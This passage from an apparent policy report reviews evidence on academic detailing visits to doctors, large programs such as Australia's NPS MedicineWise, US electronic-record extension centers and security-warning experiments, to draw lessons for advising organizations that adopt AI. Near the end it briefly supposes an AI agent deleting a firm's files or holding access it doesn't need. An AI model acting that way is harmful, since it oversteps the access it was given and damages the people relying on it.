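Solomon and colleagues sent trained pharmacists and nurses to primary care doctors in Pennsylvania to encourage testing and treatment for osteoporosis, and also mailed letters to patients. Visited doctors were no more likely than others to order a bone density test or start treatment. The trial included 828 doctors, so its size probably doesn't explain the lack of effect.

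Eccles, Steen and colleagues (2007), in *Is untargeted educational outreach visiting delivered by pharmaceutical advisers effective*, tested outreach visits by a health service's existing staff. Six pharmaceutical advisers in the north-east of England, who already visited practices as part of their job, trained in outreach visiting and encouraged doctors to use older, cheaper antidepressants first. The trial was cluster-randomized, meaning it randomly assigned whole groups, here 72 practices, to receive visits or not.

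The visits had no significant effect on prescribing for any group of antidepressants. Prescribing of the newer drugs kept rising in both sets of practices. For most of the older drugs, the results made a change of more than about 6% unlikely. The advisers visited every practice, including those with no prescribing problem. Most of the 35 practices turned down a second visit because it came too soon after the first, and only six had one.

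The Portuguese trial is the most awkward for supporters of detailing. *Effectiveness of educational outreach visits compared with usual guideline dissemination* (Pinto, Heleno and colleagues, 2018) describes how doctors were trained to visit other family doctors in the Lisbon region. The trial included 239 doctors in 38 practices. The visits lasted 15 to 20 minutes and followed the method recommended by Soumerai and Avorn, starting with questions about current practice and ending with a request for commitment. Visitors completed 89% of the planned visits, nearly all of them one to one.

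One of the three messages was to prefer omeprazole, a cheap drug for reducing stomach acid, to similar drugs that cost more. Eighteen months later, omeprazole made up 46.3% of prescriptions for this type of drug among visited doctors and 47.2% among the others. Neither of the other messages had a detectable effect after one, six or eighteen months. Pinto and colleagues designed the trial to detect an effect of five percentage points, so it might have missed one of two or three points, but the omeprazole results don't suggest one.

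These doctors had already heard the advice elsewhere. The government's guidelines appear in their prescribing software, and practices meet regularly to discuss their performance, including prescribing. A visitor with the same guidelines may have had little to add.

### A very large success in Nepal

In Nepal's Banke district, health workers often gave children with ordinary diarrhea antimicrobials and vitamins they didn't need. International guidelines recommended only zinc and oral rehydration solution, a mixture of salts and sugar in water. For *Evaluation of Academic Detailing Programme on Childhood Diarrhoea Management* (2013), Khanal, Ibrahim and colleagues sent a pharmacist and a doctor to visit health workers four times, a month apart, for 10 to 20 minutes each time.

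The researchers sent people posing as clients to find out what the health workers prescribed. Each brought a healthy child, described the symptoms and wrote down the treatment. In the visited group, 8% of health workers followed the guidelines before the visits, 65% did shortly after the last visit, and 70% did three months later. In the comparison group, the figures were 6%, 16% and 19%.

An improvement of nearly 50 points is about ten times the usual effect, and some of it may not be real. The researchers assigned people by odd and even numbers on a list, which is easier to manipulate than a random draw, and they excluded dropouts. The health workers knew that pretend clients would come, and those who had just had four conversations about diarrhea might have spotted them more easily. A national campaign was promoting zinc at the same time, but it would have reached both groups.

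Even so, these weaknesses probably don't explain the whole difference. Prescribing had a lot of room to improve, and the visitors had a new treatment to introduce and advice that health workers could use with their next patient.

### What separates the successes from the failures?

The amount of room to improve seems to matter. The Nepal program began with 8% of health workers following the guidelines. The 1983 Harvard trial chose doctors who prescribed a lot of the target drugs, while the English advisers did not select which doctors to visit. But more than half of the relevant prescriptions in Lisbon were for drugs other than omeprazole, so room to improve is not enough.

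A narrow message may help too. *Long Term Effectiveness on Prescribing of Two Multifaceted Educational Interventions* (Magrini, Formoso and colleagues, 2014) compared two approaches in Italy. When group meetings focused on using two particular drugs less, prescribing of both fell by about 10%. When the meetings covered the treatment of osteoporosis or enlarged prostates in general, only one of four measures improved. In an English trial that combined visits with feedback and automatic prompts in 178 practices, risky prescribing of painkillers and anti-clotting drugs fell slightly, but control of diabetes and blood pressure didn't improve. A doctor can stop a prescription in a few seconds, but lowering a patient's blood pressure also requires the patient's cooperation over many months.

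Repeated visits are a third possible explanation. The health workers in Nepal had four visits on one subject. The doctors in Lisbon had one visit on each of three subjects, and most of the English practices had one visit in total. But a single visit or meeting made a difference in Norway.

Explanations like these are easy to find after seeing the results, and each has exceptions. The Cochrane reviewers chose eight possible explanations in advance and tested them against 31 comparisons. None convincingly explained why some programs did better than others. With so few comparisons, the reviewers could easily have missed a real explanation, but anyone planning a new program should expect that it might fail for reasons nobody can identify beforehand.

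### How far to trust the estimates

The typical estimate of four or five points is probably somewhat too high. In many trials in the Cochrane review, researchers measured several outcomes without choosing a main one in advance, which makes it easier to emphasize whichever improved. Researchers may also be less likely to publish results from programs that failed.

Doctors who agree to take part may be more open to change than those who don't. Pinto and colleagues contacted 233 practices to recruit 38. The Norwegian researchers invited 210 doctors to have individual visits but analyzed only 146, after leaving out those who had no visit, didn't consent or weren't regularly prescribing diabetes drugs. In the comparison group, which got no visits, they kept 167 of 172 doctors. In *Interventional Pharmacoepidemiology* (2024), a talk for people who run detailing programs, Avorn warned against this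 kind of comparison because prescribers who sign up for visits may differ from those who don't. The safer method is to count everyone the trial assigned to a visit, whether or not it took place.

It is also unclear how long the effects last. Most trials in the Cochrane review followed doctors for only a short time, and in the 1983 Tennessee trial the effect had roughly halved by the second year. In 25 Australian nursing homes, the use of sedatives called benzodiazepines was 7.5 points lower at six months and still 6.0 points lower at 18 months, but the program's effect on antipsychotic use had disappeared by then. An Irish program to reduce unsuitable prescribing for older patients kept its effect for a year, but it also gave doctors treatment options for each patient.

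Another reason for caution is that Avorn, who invented academic detailing, is one of the 2025 review's eight authors. He is also the chief clinical consultant at Alosa Health, which has carried out more than 115,000 visits in 33 states and is listed among the authors' affiliations. The review began as a project for the US Veterans Health Administration, whose detailing service supported it. Avorn says he takes no payment for his detailing work and that Alosa accepts no money from drug companies, but he has spent his career on academic detailing, which is a strong tie in itself.

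The reviewers did not register their plan in advance and searched only one database, adding studies from the reference lists of earlier reviews. They rated the Nepal trial as having a low risk of bias, despite its use of odd and even numbers. They rated a Belgian trial, *The implementation of academic detailing and its effectiveness on appropriate prescribing*, as high-risk and so left it out of the main results. That trial randomized 3,529 practices whose doctors didn't know about the study. There may be good reasons for both ratings, but they show how much depends on the raters' judgment. The reviewers also called the typical change "modest" in one paragraph and wrote of "substantial improvements" in another.

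Still, Rome and colleagues published results unfavorable to their own method, including that visits alone improved only about a third of outcomes. The Cochrane reviewers, who did not include Avorn, had reached nearly the same median with an earlier set of trials. Bias could have raised the estimate, but it is unlikely to account for the whole effect. A group with no stake in detailing could check by rating the 36 studies again, since all are published.

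## What happened when visiting programs were run at scale?

A trial usually has its funding before it starts and needs doctors' cooperation for only a year or two. A permanent program has to keep persuading doctors to make time and keep raising money, often by promising to save more than it costs. Several large programs visited thousands of doctors but had more trouble proving what the visits achieved. The largest, in Australia, closed after 24 years when the government stopped funding it.

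### Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania's program began in about 2005 with money from PACE, a state plan that helps older people who don't qualify for Medicaid pay for their medicines. *New reps, new rap* (O'Reilly, 2007) reported that PACE paid $1 million a year for 11 pharmacists and nurses to make visits and for a Harvard team under Avorn to prepare the evidence. The pharmacists and nurses concentrated on doctors who had at least 25 PACE patients or prescribed a lot for them. By mid-June 2007 they had seen 716 doctors nearly 2,000 times.

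A draft evaluation that year covered only drugs that reduce stomach acid. *Cost-Effectiveness of Prescriber Education ("Academic Detailing") Programs* (2008), a policy paper in favor of such programs, summarizes the results. The evaluators compared the seven months before the visits with the seven months after. Relative to unvisited doctors in the same counties, each visited doctor cost PACE about $120 less a month, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

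The evaluation put the savings at about $570,000 a year, assuming the change lasted a full year. Nearly half came from the 92 heaviest prescribers, who saved PACE an average of about $1,500 each in six months, compared with about $390 each for the lightest prescribers. This supports Soumerai and Avorn's advice to concentrate on heavy prescribers.

PACE's director, Tom Snedden, told O'Reilly that the program was already covering its $1 million cost. The evaluation, which the service had helped write, found savings of only a little over half that amount. Savings on other drugs, or by other insurers whose patients saw the same doctors, may well have made up the rest, but the evaluation didn't measure them.

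The drug industry had a different objection. Clement Cypra, of the trade group Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, said that representatives' information had to meet federal standards, while there was "no oversight" of the academic detailers' evidence. Avorn called the comment "ridiculous, offensive, self-serving and ill-informed" and said his team's information was above reproach.

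Cypra had a point, and Avorn didn't answer it. The US Food and Drug Administration polices what companies say about their drugs but doesn't check independent visitors in a similar way, though federal rules don't stop a company representative from mentioning only the favorable trials. Avorn would have done better to reply that the Pennsylvania leaflets presented their evidence, so anyone could check it. "Life after Vioxx", for example, covered the heart risks of common painkillers drug by drug and stated where the studies conflicted.

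Doctors probably didn't check the information much. Mario Sebastianelli, a kidney specialist in Scranton, trusted it because it came from Harvard, though he thought the program put "a major emphasis on cost". He saw both kinds of visitor and considered it a doctor's job to allow for the slant of each. A program without a famous university behind it would have to earn that trust another way.

### Do the visits pay for themselves?

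Much of the hope that visits would save money came from an estimate that Soumerai and Avorn published in 1986, often quoted as two dollars saved for every dollar spent. They started from the 1983 trial, in which visits saved Medicaid about $105 per doctor over nine months, or about $140 over a year if the effect lasted. They then modeled a program for 10,000 doctors a year, assuming that a visitor would see an average of 5.4 doctors a day and that the effect would disappear in the second year. The most likely result was a saving of $1.80 per dollar spent.

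Some of this was cautious, because it counted only savings to Medicaid, although the same doctors also treated other patients, and in the Tennessee trial part of the effect lasted into a second year. The pace of 5.4 doctors a day for each visitor was optimistic. The *Vermont Academic Detailing Program FY25 Annual Program Report* (Wood and Cote, 2026) lists a total of 363 prescribers who attended a session in the year to June 2025. At 5.4 a day, one visitor would see them all in about three months.

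The trial itself may not have made money. The 2008 policy paper reports that the savings more than covered the program, but it also gives a cost of about $100 per visit, and the trial offered each doctor two visits. If both figures are right, Medicaid's first-year savings of $140 per doctor fell short of the cost of about $200, and the profit depends on the larger program in the model.

Whether a program pays also depends on what it recommends. Mason and colleagues (2001), in *When Is It Cost-effective to Change the Behavior of Health Professionals*, pointed out that a treatment can be good value when persuading doctors to use it isn't. The cost of the visits has to be spread over the patients whose treatment changes:

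Cost per year of life gained = (extra cost of the treatment per patient + cost of visits per patient changed) ÷ years of life gained per patient

Suppose a visit costs $200 and changes the treatment of one patient. If the new drug prolongs that patient's life, the $200 will usually be a small part of the cost-effectiveness calculation. If the two drugs work equally well, the visit produces no health gain, so it is worthwhile only if the cheaper drug saves more than $200.

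In a British trial, visits to encourage a life-prolonging heart failure drug cost about $2,600 per year of life gained, which is good value, although spending on the drug went up. Visits in the same trial to encourage older, cheaper antidepressants cost $82 for every $75 they saved. The 2008 paper lists this trial and several others, with amounts in dollars.

| Program | What changed | Financial result |
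|---|---|---|
| Norway, blood pressure | 17% of patients got the recommended cheap drugs, against 11% | $454 per additional patient; projected national savings of about $762,000 a year |
| Houston, childhood vaccination | Rates rose 3–5%, possibly by chance | Cost more than the likely savings |
| Florida health plan, stomach acid | 96% got the recommended treatment, against 10% | No difference in total costs over six months |
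| Midwestern US health plan, three drug groups | Drug costs rose 0.9%, against 2.9% | About $232,000 saved in six months |
| Australia, anti-inflammatory painkillers | 28% less dispensing; 70% fewer admissions for stomach and bowel disorders | Net benefit of $745,000 to $1,028,000 |

The two programs with the largest measured savings, in the Midwest and Australia, were not randomized trials, so part of the savings may have come from differences between the doctors. In Florida, the savings on drugs paid for extra tests that patients should have had. In Australia, the savings on drugs roughly covered the cost of the project, and the avoided hospital admissions were worth more than those savings, so a payer who counted only the drug bill would miss most of the benefit.

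### One trial and 18,000 doctors

American researchers also used visits to spread the findings of a single large trial. ALLHAT compared blood pressure drugs in 33,357 people over eight years and cost $102 million. According to *A quasi-experimental test of an intervention to increase the use of thiazide-based treatment*, the trial showed that regimens built on thiazides, which are old and inexpensive drugs, were more cost-effective than the others. The results received great attention in the medical and general press when they came out in December 2002, and national guidelines adopted them, but doctors' routine practice changed very little.

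Between 2004 and 2007, visitors took the findings to more than 18,000 doctors in 41 states. Petersen reports in *New study suggests academic detailing improves reliance on clinical guidelines* that thiazide prescribing rose by 8.7% in counties that had visits and by 3.9% in counties that didn't, so nearly half of the rise in the visited counties might have happened anyway. The researchers had pharmacy data only by county, so they couldn't tell whether the doctors who had visits were the ones who changed their prescribing. The counties also weren't randomly assigned.

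That evidence is weaker than a trial's, but the project showed that visitors could cover a very large area. The difference between the counties also suggests that doctors still needed someone to bring them the results of a well-publicized study. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) soon announced that it would support 9,000 visits over three years.

### Australia's national service

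Australia made visits a permanent national service. In 1997 its government announced A$22 million to establish the National Prescribing Service, later called NPS MedicineWise. *NPS MedicineWise*, a history by NPS staff (Weekes, Blogg and colleagues, 2018), describes an independent, not-for-profit company with 26 founding member organizations. Most represented doctors, pharmacists or patients, but one was Medicines Australia, the drug manufacturers' association. The consultation that shaped the company had recommended constructive partnerships with the industry.

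Its first program, on stomach ulcers, began in late 1998 with a newsletter, a case study, and a report comparing each general practitioner's prescribing with that of peers. Visits began in 1999, with a small group of trained visitors covering two topics. By 2018 the service had trained more than 500 academic detailers, who had made over 300,000 visits.

Australia's NPS MedicineWise combined visits with other methods from the beginning, as many of the more successful programs in the trials did. It added group discussions because general practitioners asked for them. It also gave doctors tools to audit their own care of patients, and in 2009 it began advising on medical tests, such as scans for low back pain. From 2011 it built MedicineInsight, a database of patient records that covered 650 practices with 3.6 million regular patients by 2018.

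The government's contracts required the service to show savings every year. Weekes and colleagues estimated total savings by 2018 at nearly A$1.1 billion, with about A$999 million saved on subsidized medicines and the rest on tests. Rigby, a former director of the company, calls this a twofold net return in the 2022 editorial *The end of NPS MedicineWise*.

The service estimated savings with a time series. Analysts extended the trend in monthly prescriptions from before a program, compared it with what doctors prescribed afterward, and multiplied the difference by the price of the drugs. The service used this method only for programs that aimed to reduce the use of drugs with high annual spending.

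Like the weaker studies of leaflets, this method can credit a program with changes that had other causes, because a national service has no unvisited group for comparison. For example, after a program that ran in 2009, the rate at which pharmacies dispensed strong stomach acid drugs was down by 6.7% in March 2015 and 8.6% in June 2016, but other factors could have changed prescribing over those years.

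The service also had some evidence on patients' health. In a large Australian study, more patients received the recommended drugs after a 2011 program on heart failure, and unplanned hospital stays and deaths fell about a year later. That order is what one would expect if the program had worked, but this study also followed trends over time.

### The review and the commercial arm

The government announced in its 2017–18 budget that it would cut the service's funding by A$40 million over four years, and then commissioned a review. *Review of the Quality Use of Medicines Program's Delivery by NPS MedicineWise* (Sansom, 2019) drew on 54 submissions and 26 interviews. Nearly everyone valued the service's materials. But the service's performance indicators left out some of what the grant paid for, so officials couldn't tell whether it had delivered everything. Its accounts didn't show what each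 program cost. The service also evaluated its own programs, and stakeholders complained that it didn't publish the outcomes.

Sansom also examined VentureWise, a subsidiary that the service set up in 2014 or 2015. Rigby explains that it was meant to raise revenue and give the company financial stability. NPS MedicineWise's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) lists pharmaceutical manufacturers and health insurers among the organizations it worked with. An appendix to Sansom's report lists VentureWise projects that used MedicineInsight data, which the service collected from general practices.

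The service advised doctors on when to prescribe less of a company's drug, while its subsidiary had reason to keep that company as a client. Doctors could not easily tell whether a client had influenced a recommendation, so the conflict was damaging even if none ever had. The Royal Australian College of General Practitioners called for a separate, independent review of VentureWise in *The review of the Quality Use of Medicines program’s delivery* (2019). Clarke and Hoffman's *RIP NPS* reports that conflicts of interest related to VentureWise were among the main concerns in Sansom's review.

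In 2020 the service closed VentureWise, a subsidiary meant to make it less dependent on the government. Clarke and Hoffman describe a survey two years later in which 45% of general practitioners thought the service was very independent, politically and commercially, and 49% thought it was only moderately or somewhat independent. The survey doesn't show whether the doubts came from VentureWise or from the government paying for the service and expecting it to save money. Still, VentureWise had given people another reason to question the service's advice.

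### How the service lost its funding

The Department of Health's *Government Response to the Review's Recommendations* (2022) shows that the government accepted many of Sansom's recommendations and wrote them into a new grant agreement. The grant was worth nearly A$66.5 million from January 2020 to June 2022. It required savings of A$70 million a year on medicines and A$13 million on tests. In March 2022 the government announced that it would end this arrangement. The opposition promised to review the decision, won the election in May, and hired the consulting firm Deloitte.

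Deloitte's *Rapid Review of proposed Quality Use of Diagnostic, Therapeutics and Pathology Program* (2022) found that the service had met its target for medicines in 2020–21, saving an estimated A$74.3 million, but had saved only A$3.5 million on tests. Deloitte couldn't trace the source of the A$96.4 million that the service said it had saved on tests over five years. It also warned that it is hard to credit one organization with savings in such a complicated system, which limits the targets' usefulness.

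Deloitte also criticized the service's reach. Each evaluated program had involved about 27% to 33% of Australia's general practitioners, which Deloitte thought was low for an organization of its standing. *NPS MedicineWise to 'cease operations' at the end of 2022* (Woodley, 2022) reports that the service said its programs and resources reached all of the country's general practitioners. Both claims could be true if nearly every doctor used something from the service but only about a third joined any one program. Reaching a third of a country's general practitioners on a single topic is a lot compared with most visiting programs.

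Deloitte supported the redesign but wanted immediate action to limit the risks, including the loss of the service's skilled staff. The Medical Republic's *NPS MedicineWise transition risky* presented this as a warning that the government may have underestimated the difficulty. The new government went ahead, and the service, which had about 170 staff, closed at the end of December 2022.

The company was legally independent, but it couldn't survive without its main funder. The Medical Republic's *NPS MedicineWise confirms time's up* reports that its board considered a merger and other sources of money. But almost all of its funding was about to disappear, and the government owned most of its intellectual property and other assets. Katherine Burchfield, its chief executive, said things would have been different if the company had been able to use those assets.

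The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, a government body that answers to Parliament and the health minister, was to take over MedicineInsight, the service's website and its role in overseeing the good use of medicines. Funding for educating doctors moved to competitive grants, with over A$10 million a year planned for health professionals and over A$2 million for consumers. The old grant was worth about A$27 million a year, but it also paid for work that moved to the commission, so the totals aren't directly comparable.

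Sansom told Clarke and Hoffman that the government was still supporting the good use of medicines, just in a different way. In their survey, 81% of general practitioners said the government had made the wrong decision, but only about half were convinced that the service had been achieving its aims. Eighteen months after the closure, the service's former journal, *Australian Prescriber*, published *Quality use of medicines* (2024), an article subtitled "who owns it now?"

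### What other payers want

Health insurers pay for visits too. They keep what they save on drugs, so they have a clear reason to fund visits like those in the Midwestern plan. They have less reason to fund advice that raises spending now and prevents illness years later, when the patient may have a different insurer. An insurer running its own program could give accurate advice and still choose only topics where the right drug is also the cheaper one.

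The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US veterans, has more reason to think ahead because it employs the doctors, buys the drugs and often treats the same patients for decades. Its detailing service has encouraged doctors to reduce risky opioid prescribing and to prescribe more naloxone, which reverses overdoses but adds to the drug bill. Prescribers who received visits went on to prescribe several times as much naloxone as those who didn't, but the service hadn't assigned the visits at random, and those already keen to prescribe it may have been the most likely to accept a visit.

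Norway ran a national campaign of visits to general practitioners about opioids. *Can academic detailing reduce opioid prescriptions in chronic non-cancer pain?* compares municipalities where more than three-quarters of general practitioners had a visit with municipalities where none did, and reports a decrease in opioid prescriptions in the visited ones. Comparing whole municipalities reduces the bias that comes from doctors volunteering for visits, but places where most doctors agree to a visit may still differ from places that had none.

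Vermont pays for its program with a fee on drug manufacturers. Wood and Cote consider this reliable income one of the program's most important advantages over programs in other states and countries. The companies have no say over the topics, and the legislature doesn't have to find the money from general taxes each year. The legislature could still repeal the fee, and the companies have a reason to lobby for that.

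Vermont's program also illustrates how a funder's targets affect what a program can show. Its grant sets targets of at least 180 sessions a year and 75% of participants reporting a change in their practice. The program delivered 181 sessions one year and 183 the next. In surveys a few months after the sessions, 93% of participants reported an effect on their prescribing, but that figure includes people who answered "not applicable". Results were lower on more specific questions. After sessions on opioids, 47% said they were more likely to prescribe naloxone. Wood and Cote themselves urge caution because the answers reflect perceptions, not behavior.

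Legal settlements have paid for some programs. In 2004 the drug company Warner-Lambert, by then part of Pfizer, agreed to pay $430 million for illegally promoting Neurontin, an epilepsy drug, for unapproved uses. State attorneys general used part of the money for grants to educate prescribers and the public, including through academic detailing. A company that has already settled can't influence the advice. But the settlement is paid only once, so a program that depends on it has to find another funder before the money runs out.

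Drug companies can supply the visitors. In the clearest test, a British trial, Warwickshire's health authority had company representatives promote its advice on ulcer drugs. Freemantle (2000), in *Sleeping with the enemy*, reports that five of the six companies cooperated well and that there were no reports of representatives straying from their agreed role. Of the 140 practitioners in the practices assigned to visits, 102 received at least one.

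Although the partnership worked, prescribing moved toward the guidelines just as much in the practices without these visits, and drug costs didn't differ either. An evaluator using a time series like Australia's might have credited the representatives with the improvement. The trial offers some reassurance that a public body can hold companies to an agreed message. AI companies that fund training for teachers and small firms have a different role, since they usually leave others to deliver it.

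### The American resource center

The United States has no national service like Australia's, but the National Resource Center for Academic Detailing (NaRCAD) trains people for local programs. NaRCAD was founded in 2010 and is now part of Boston Medical Center, according to its *Virtual Detailing 101 Techniques Training* (2026). The center has trained about 1,400 healthcare professionals. AHRQ has supported its annual conferences since 2013, and NIH RePORTER's *NaRCAD's International Conference Series* lists a $45,625 grant for them.

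AHRQ largely stopped funding research in 2025. Healthcare Innovation's *AHRQ Grant Cancellations Escalate Fears Over Future of U.S. Health Services Research* reports that the agency had issued no new research grants since April 2025 and had lost about 80% of its staff. AcademyHealth's *Non-Continuation of AHRQ Research and Training Awards* (2026) counts 150 research and training awards, worth about $94 million in promised money, that the agency didn't renew between fall 2025 and summer 2026. Most recipients learned the reason from a form letter in July 2026, typically almost a year after their money had stopped.

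Congress gave AHRQ about $345 million for 2026, so a lack of money from Congress wasn't the problem. Roll Call's *HHS research agency ends funding for dozens of health studies* reports that AHRQ told researchers it was shifting to priorities such as patient safety and antibiotic resistance. One of the projects it dropped was a 40-hospital trial on using antibiotics more carefully.

NaRCAD is still active. In May 2026 it announced a broader strategy, new consultation services, and a one-day online summit that cost $399 to attend. *Smarter Workflows, Same Human Connection* (2026), an October episode of its podcast, describes a Canadian program that uses AI to summarize evidence and handle paperwork so that its visitors can concentrate on conversations. Illinois ADVANCE's *NaRCAD 14th International Conference on Academic Detailing* (2026) lists this year's conference for November 12 and 13 in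 Boston.

Fees from programs that already have budgets can support training and conferences, but they are less likely to pay for an untested idea like the one Avorn took to the government in 1979. In September 2026, he wrote on NaRCAD's blog that AHRQ had funded that first study and that the agency "barely exists anymore". He wondered how many young researchers would now be unable to launch odd new ideas of their own.

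## Has independent outreach worked for other organizations adopting technology?

A doctor who gets an independent visit usually has to decide which drug to prescribe, while an organization that adopts AI has to choose software, configure it and keep it secure, often without a specialist on staff. Governments and researchers have tried several ways of helping organizations in that position. Some produced only program reports, but others included randomized experiments.

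### Electronic records in small medical practices

In 2007 fewer than 4% of American office-based doctors had a full electronic record system, with features such as sending prescriptions to pharmacies. A 2009 law offered doctors money to adopt these systems and paid for local advisers to help them. The advisers worked for Regional Extension Centers, which the government modeled on agricultural extension. According to the official evaluation, American Institutes for Research's *Evaluation of the Regional Extension Center Program* (2016), the government spent more than $700 million on centers run by 60 local organizations. The goal was to help 100,000 clinicians, mainly in small practices and in clinics with many poor or uninsured patients.

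Most advisers contacted each practice at least every two weeks and worked mostly face to face. They helped practices choose a system, reorganize their work around it, negotiate with the vendor and meet privacy and security rules. Some took the staff through every step, while others left worksheets and came back to check on progress. One adviser called the method "general pressure relentlessly applied". The centers had more success with doctors when they hired people the doctors already trusted. They also brought together practices that used the same product, because no adviser could know every product well.

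An AI adviser would do similar work and would probably have similar trouble with vendors. Center staff complained of inaccurate advertising, extra fees for essential functions and long waits for support. Some federally certified systems seemed unable to produce the reports doctors needed to qualify for their payments. Many vendors ignored the centers' attempts to build a relationship, and the evaluators found no reliable way around these problems.

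An employee of one vendor argued that a center should work mainly with about five vendors, since 700 vendors were selling 1,300 certified products. Advisers who did this would know five products well but would also have a reason to recommend one of them.

The centers' funding created another bias. After a basic grant, the government paid them up to $5,000 per clinician, in stages, as the clinician enrolled, adopted a system and met the federal standard for "meaningful use" of it. The centers therefore had no stake in which system a practice bought, but they lost money if they advised it not to buy one.

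By December 2014 more than 130,000 participants had adopted electronic records and more than 100,000 had met the standard, at a cost of roughly $7,000 for each one who met it. Doctors without help were adopting records too, so the evaluators compared participants with similar doctors who had not enrolled. Among doctors who didn't already have a system, 89% of participants adopted one, compared with 58% of the others. Federal payments for meeting the standard went to 68% of participants and 12% of the others. Healthcare Dive reports that an earlier government study also found that Medicare doctors who worked with a center were twice as likely to get the payments. In Health Data Management's *As funding ends, Regional Extension Centers adjust business models*, the responsible agency's chief medical officer cited the 68% figure as strong evidence of the program's success.

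This overstates what the figure can show, because nobody assigned doctors to the centers at random. The evaluators matched doctors on characteristics such as type of practice, but they didn't know why some had stayed out, and some of those may not have wanted electronic records. In their data, about 35% of participants had acquired a system in 2009 or earlier, before the centers opened, compared with 21% of the others, which suggests that the groups differed from the start. Medicare would also pay doctors up to $44,000 for meeting the standard, and the centers helped them apply. Doctors who wanted the money had a good reason to enroll, so the gap in payments partly reflects who was trying to get them.

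The evaluation provides little evidence about safety. Sixteen percent of participants said that protecting data privacy and security had been difficult, compared with 9% of nonparticipants. The centers may have attracted practices that were already struggling, or made practices aware of problems they would otherwise have missed. The evaluation lacked the earlier data needed to distinguish between these explanations. About 85% of participants also got help from their vendor, so for most participants the centers supplemented vendor help rather than replacing it.

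When the grants ran out, only 22 centers had secured money to continue. Many planned to charge fees, but the staff and doctors interviewed agreed that most practices wouldn't or couldn't pay. Some advisers had already left for hospitals and vendors.

The centers are the closest precedent for AI in the kind of help they gave and the kind of organization they helped. But they were promoting adoption, backed by large payments. A service that sometimes advises against adopting AI could not expect the enthusiasm that doctors had for receiving $44,000.

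### Warnings to people who run insecure systems

Computer security offers better experiments on a narrower kind of outreach. Researchers can scan the internet for machines with a known flaw, warn a random selection of the people responsible, and scan again to see who has fixed it. The researchers have nothing to sell, and they don't have to rely on what recipients say they did.

An early test followed Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read a server's memory. The flaw became public in April 2014 and got worldwide publicity, but three weeks later researchers were still finding hundreds of thousands of vulnerable machines. They set aside devices whose owners probably couldn't fix them and randomly split the 4,648 contacts for most of the rest in half. They emailed the first half a list of their vulnerable machines, an explanation of the flaw and a link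 to a repair guide. Eight days later, 39.5% of these contacts had fixed at least one machine, compared with 26.8% of those who had not yet been emailed.

All seventeen recipients who answered a survey already knew about Heartbleed and had done something about it. Most commonly, they had missed the machines listed in the email or didn't control them directly, so the list was the useful part of the email for them.

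In early 2016, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 44,790 vulnerable websites, described in *Hey, You Have a Problem*. Nearly all of the sites used outdated versions of WordPress, a popular program for building websites. The other 925 were among the most visited sites on the internet and had flaws in their scripts that their operators probably didn't know about. The researchers randomly divided the sites into five groups and sent no warnings for one of them. For the other four, they sent warnings either to standard email addresses such as webmaster, to the site's registered owner, to the hosting company, or to computer emergency response teams, which coordinate the handling of security problems.

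A year later, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Didn’t You Hear Me?*, tested different styles of email on more than 24,000 sites. Some had WordPress flaws, and others had accidentally published the full history of their code, which can contain passwords.

| Flaw | Fixed without a warning | Fixed after a warning | Time after first warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, 2014 | 26.8% | 39.5% | 8 days |
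| WordPress, 2016 | 23.3% | 25.8% | About a month |
| Scripts on popular sites, 2016 | 2.2% | 12.6% | About a month |
| WordPress, 2017 | 14.2% | 16.5% | 6 weeks |
| Published code history, 2017 | 13.0% | 24.1% | 6 weeks |

The Heartbleed row counts contacts who fixed at least one machine, and the other rows count websites. Warnings raised repair rates by 10 to 13 percentage points for three of the flaws, but by only two or three points for WordPress. WordPress sites can often update themselves, so many were fixed without anyone reading an email. The researchers suspected that nobody maintained many of the rest. Warnings seem to help most when someone maintains the system but doesn't know about a specific problem in it. The visits in Lisbon may have failed for a related reason, since the doctors there had already heard the advice.

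Most warnings were never opened. In 2016 recipients opened only 5.8% of the 35,832 reports, though about 40% of those sites fixed the flaw. In 2017 only about one in nine operators opened the report about their published code, though about three-quarters of those who did fixed the problem. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) still describes finding reliable contacts for so many affected parties as a challenge, and *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study of how website hosting companies handle warnings, calls repair rates "consistently low".

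### What the message says and who sends it

Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, varied the content and recipients of security warnings. The most effective emails went directly to the contact registered for a network and included the details in the email itself. Two weeks after such an email, recipients were about three times as likely as unwarned operators to have secured industrial control systems that were exposed to the internet. Shorter emails did somewhat worse, though the difference could have been due to chance. Fewer than 60% of the operators who took action fixed all their machines, and a second email to those who had ignored the first made no difference.

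Sending warnings through intermediaries was less reliable than contacting operators directly. Some national response teams passed the warnings on and others apparently didn't. Operators whose warnings went to the American team did no better than those who got no warning. But in the 2016 website experiment, intermediaries did about as well as direct contact. A trade association might be a good way to reach small firms that use AI, but someone would have to check that the advice reached them.

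Warnings did little to get operators to fix one of the flaws Li and colleagues tested, which let attackers use other people's servers to flood a victim with traffic. Few operators acted, perhaps because they usually weren't the victims, though the study can't confirm this. If that is the reason, firms may also ignore some AI advice. A firm has a strong interest in stopping an AI agent from deleting its own files, but less interest in finding out whether its hiring software rejects good applicants.

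Recipients often doubted the sender. In a survey after the 2017 experiment, several said the warning looked like fraud, and one American had never heard of Saarland University, where the researchers worked. People also distrusted the link to the full report. But a digital signature proving who had sent the email didn't increase repairs, and Stock and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the sender's reputation made no difference. The survey answers came mostly from people who had fixed their sites, so they may not explain why others didn't.

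The 2017 researchers also looked up contact details by hand for sites that had shown no sign of reading the emails, and reached 364 of them by phone, letter, social media, web form or a new email. Of the 46 sites they phoned, eight opened the report and four of those fixed the flaw. None of the 91 that got another email opened the report. The work took about 60 hours, and 19 sites fixed the flaw after opening the report, or roughly one for every three hours of work. This part of the study had no comparison group, so some of these sites might have fixed the flaw anyway. The researchers concluded that phone calls and letters cost too much to use on a large scale, but a visiting program would consider three hours per changed practice very little time.

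These operators resemble AI deployers more than doctors do, since they run technology that can harm them and other people. The experiments show that free, specific advice from a stranger can change what some organizations do. But the researchers could see the flaw from outside and knew exactly how to fix it. An adviser would have to ask a firm whether its AI agent has access to files it doesn't need, because an internet scan can't reveal that. Many AI problems also have no patch to install.

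### Advice with enforcement behind it

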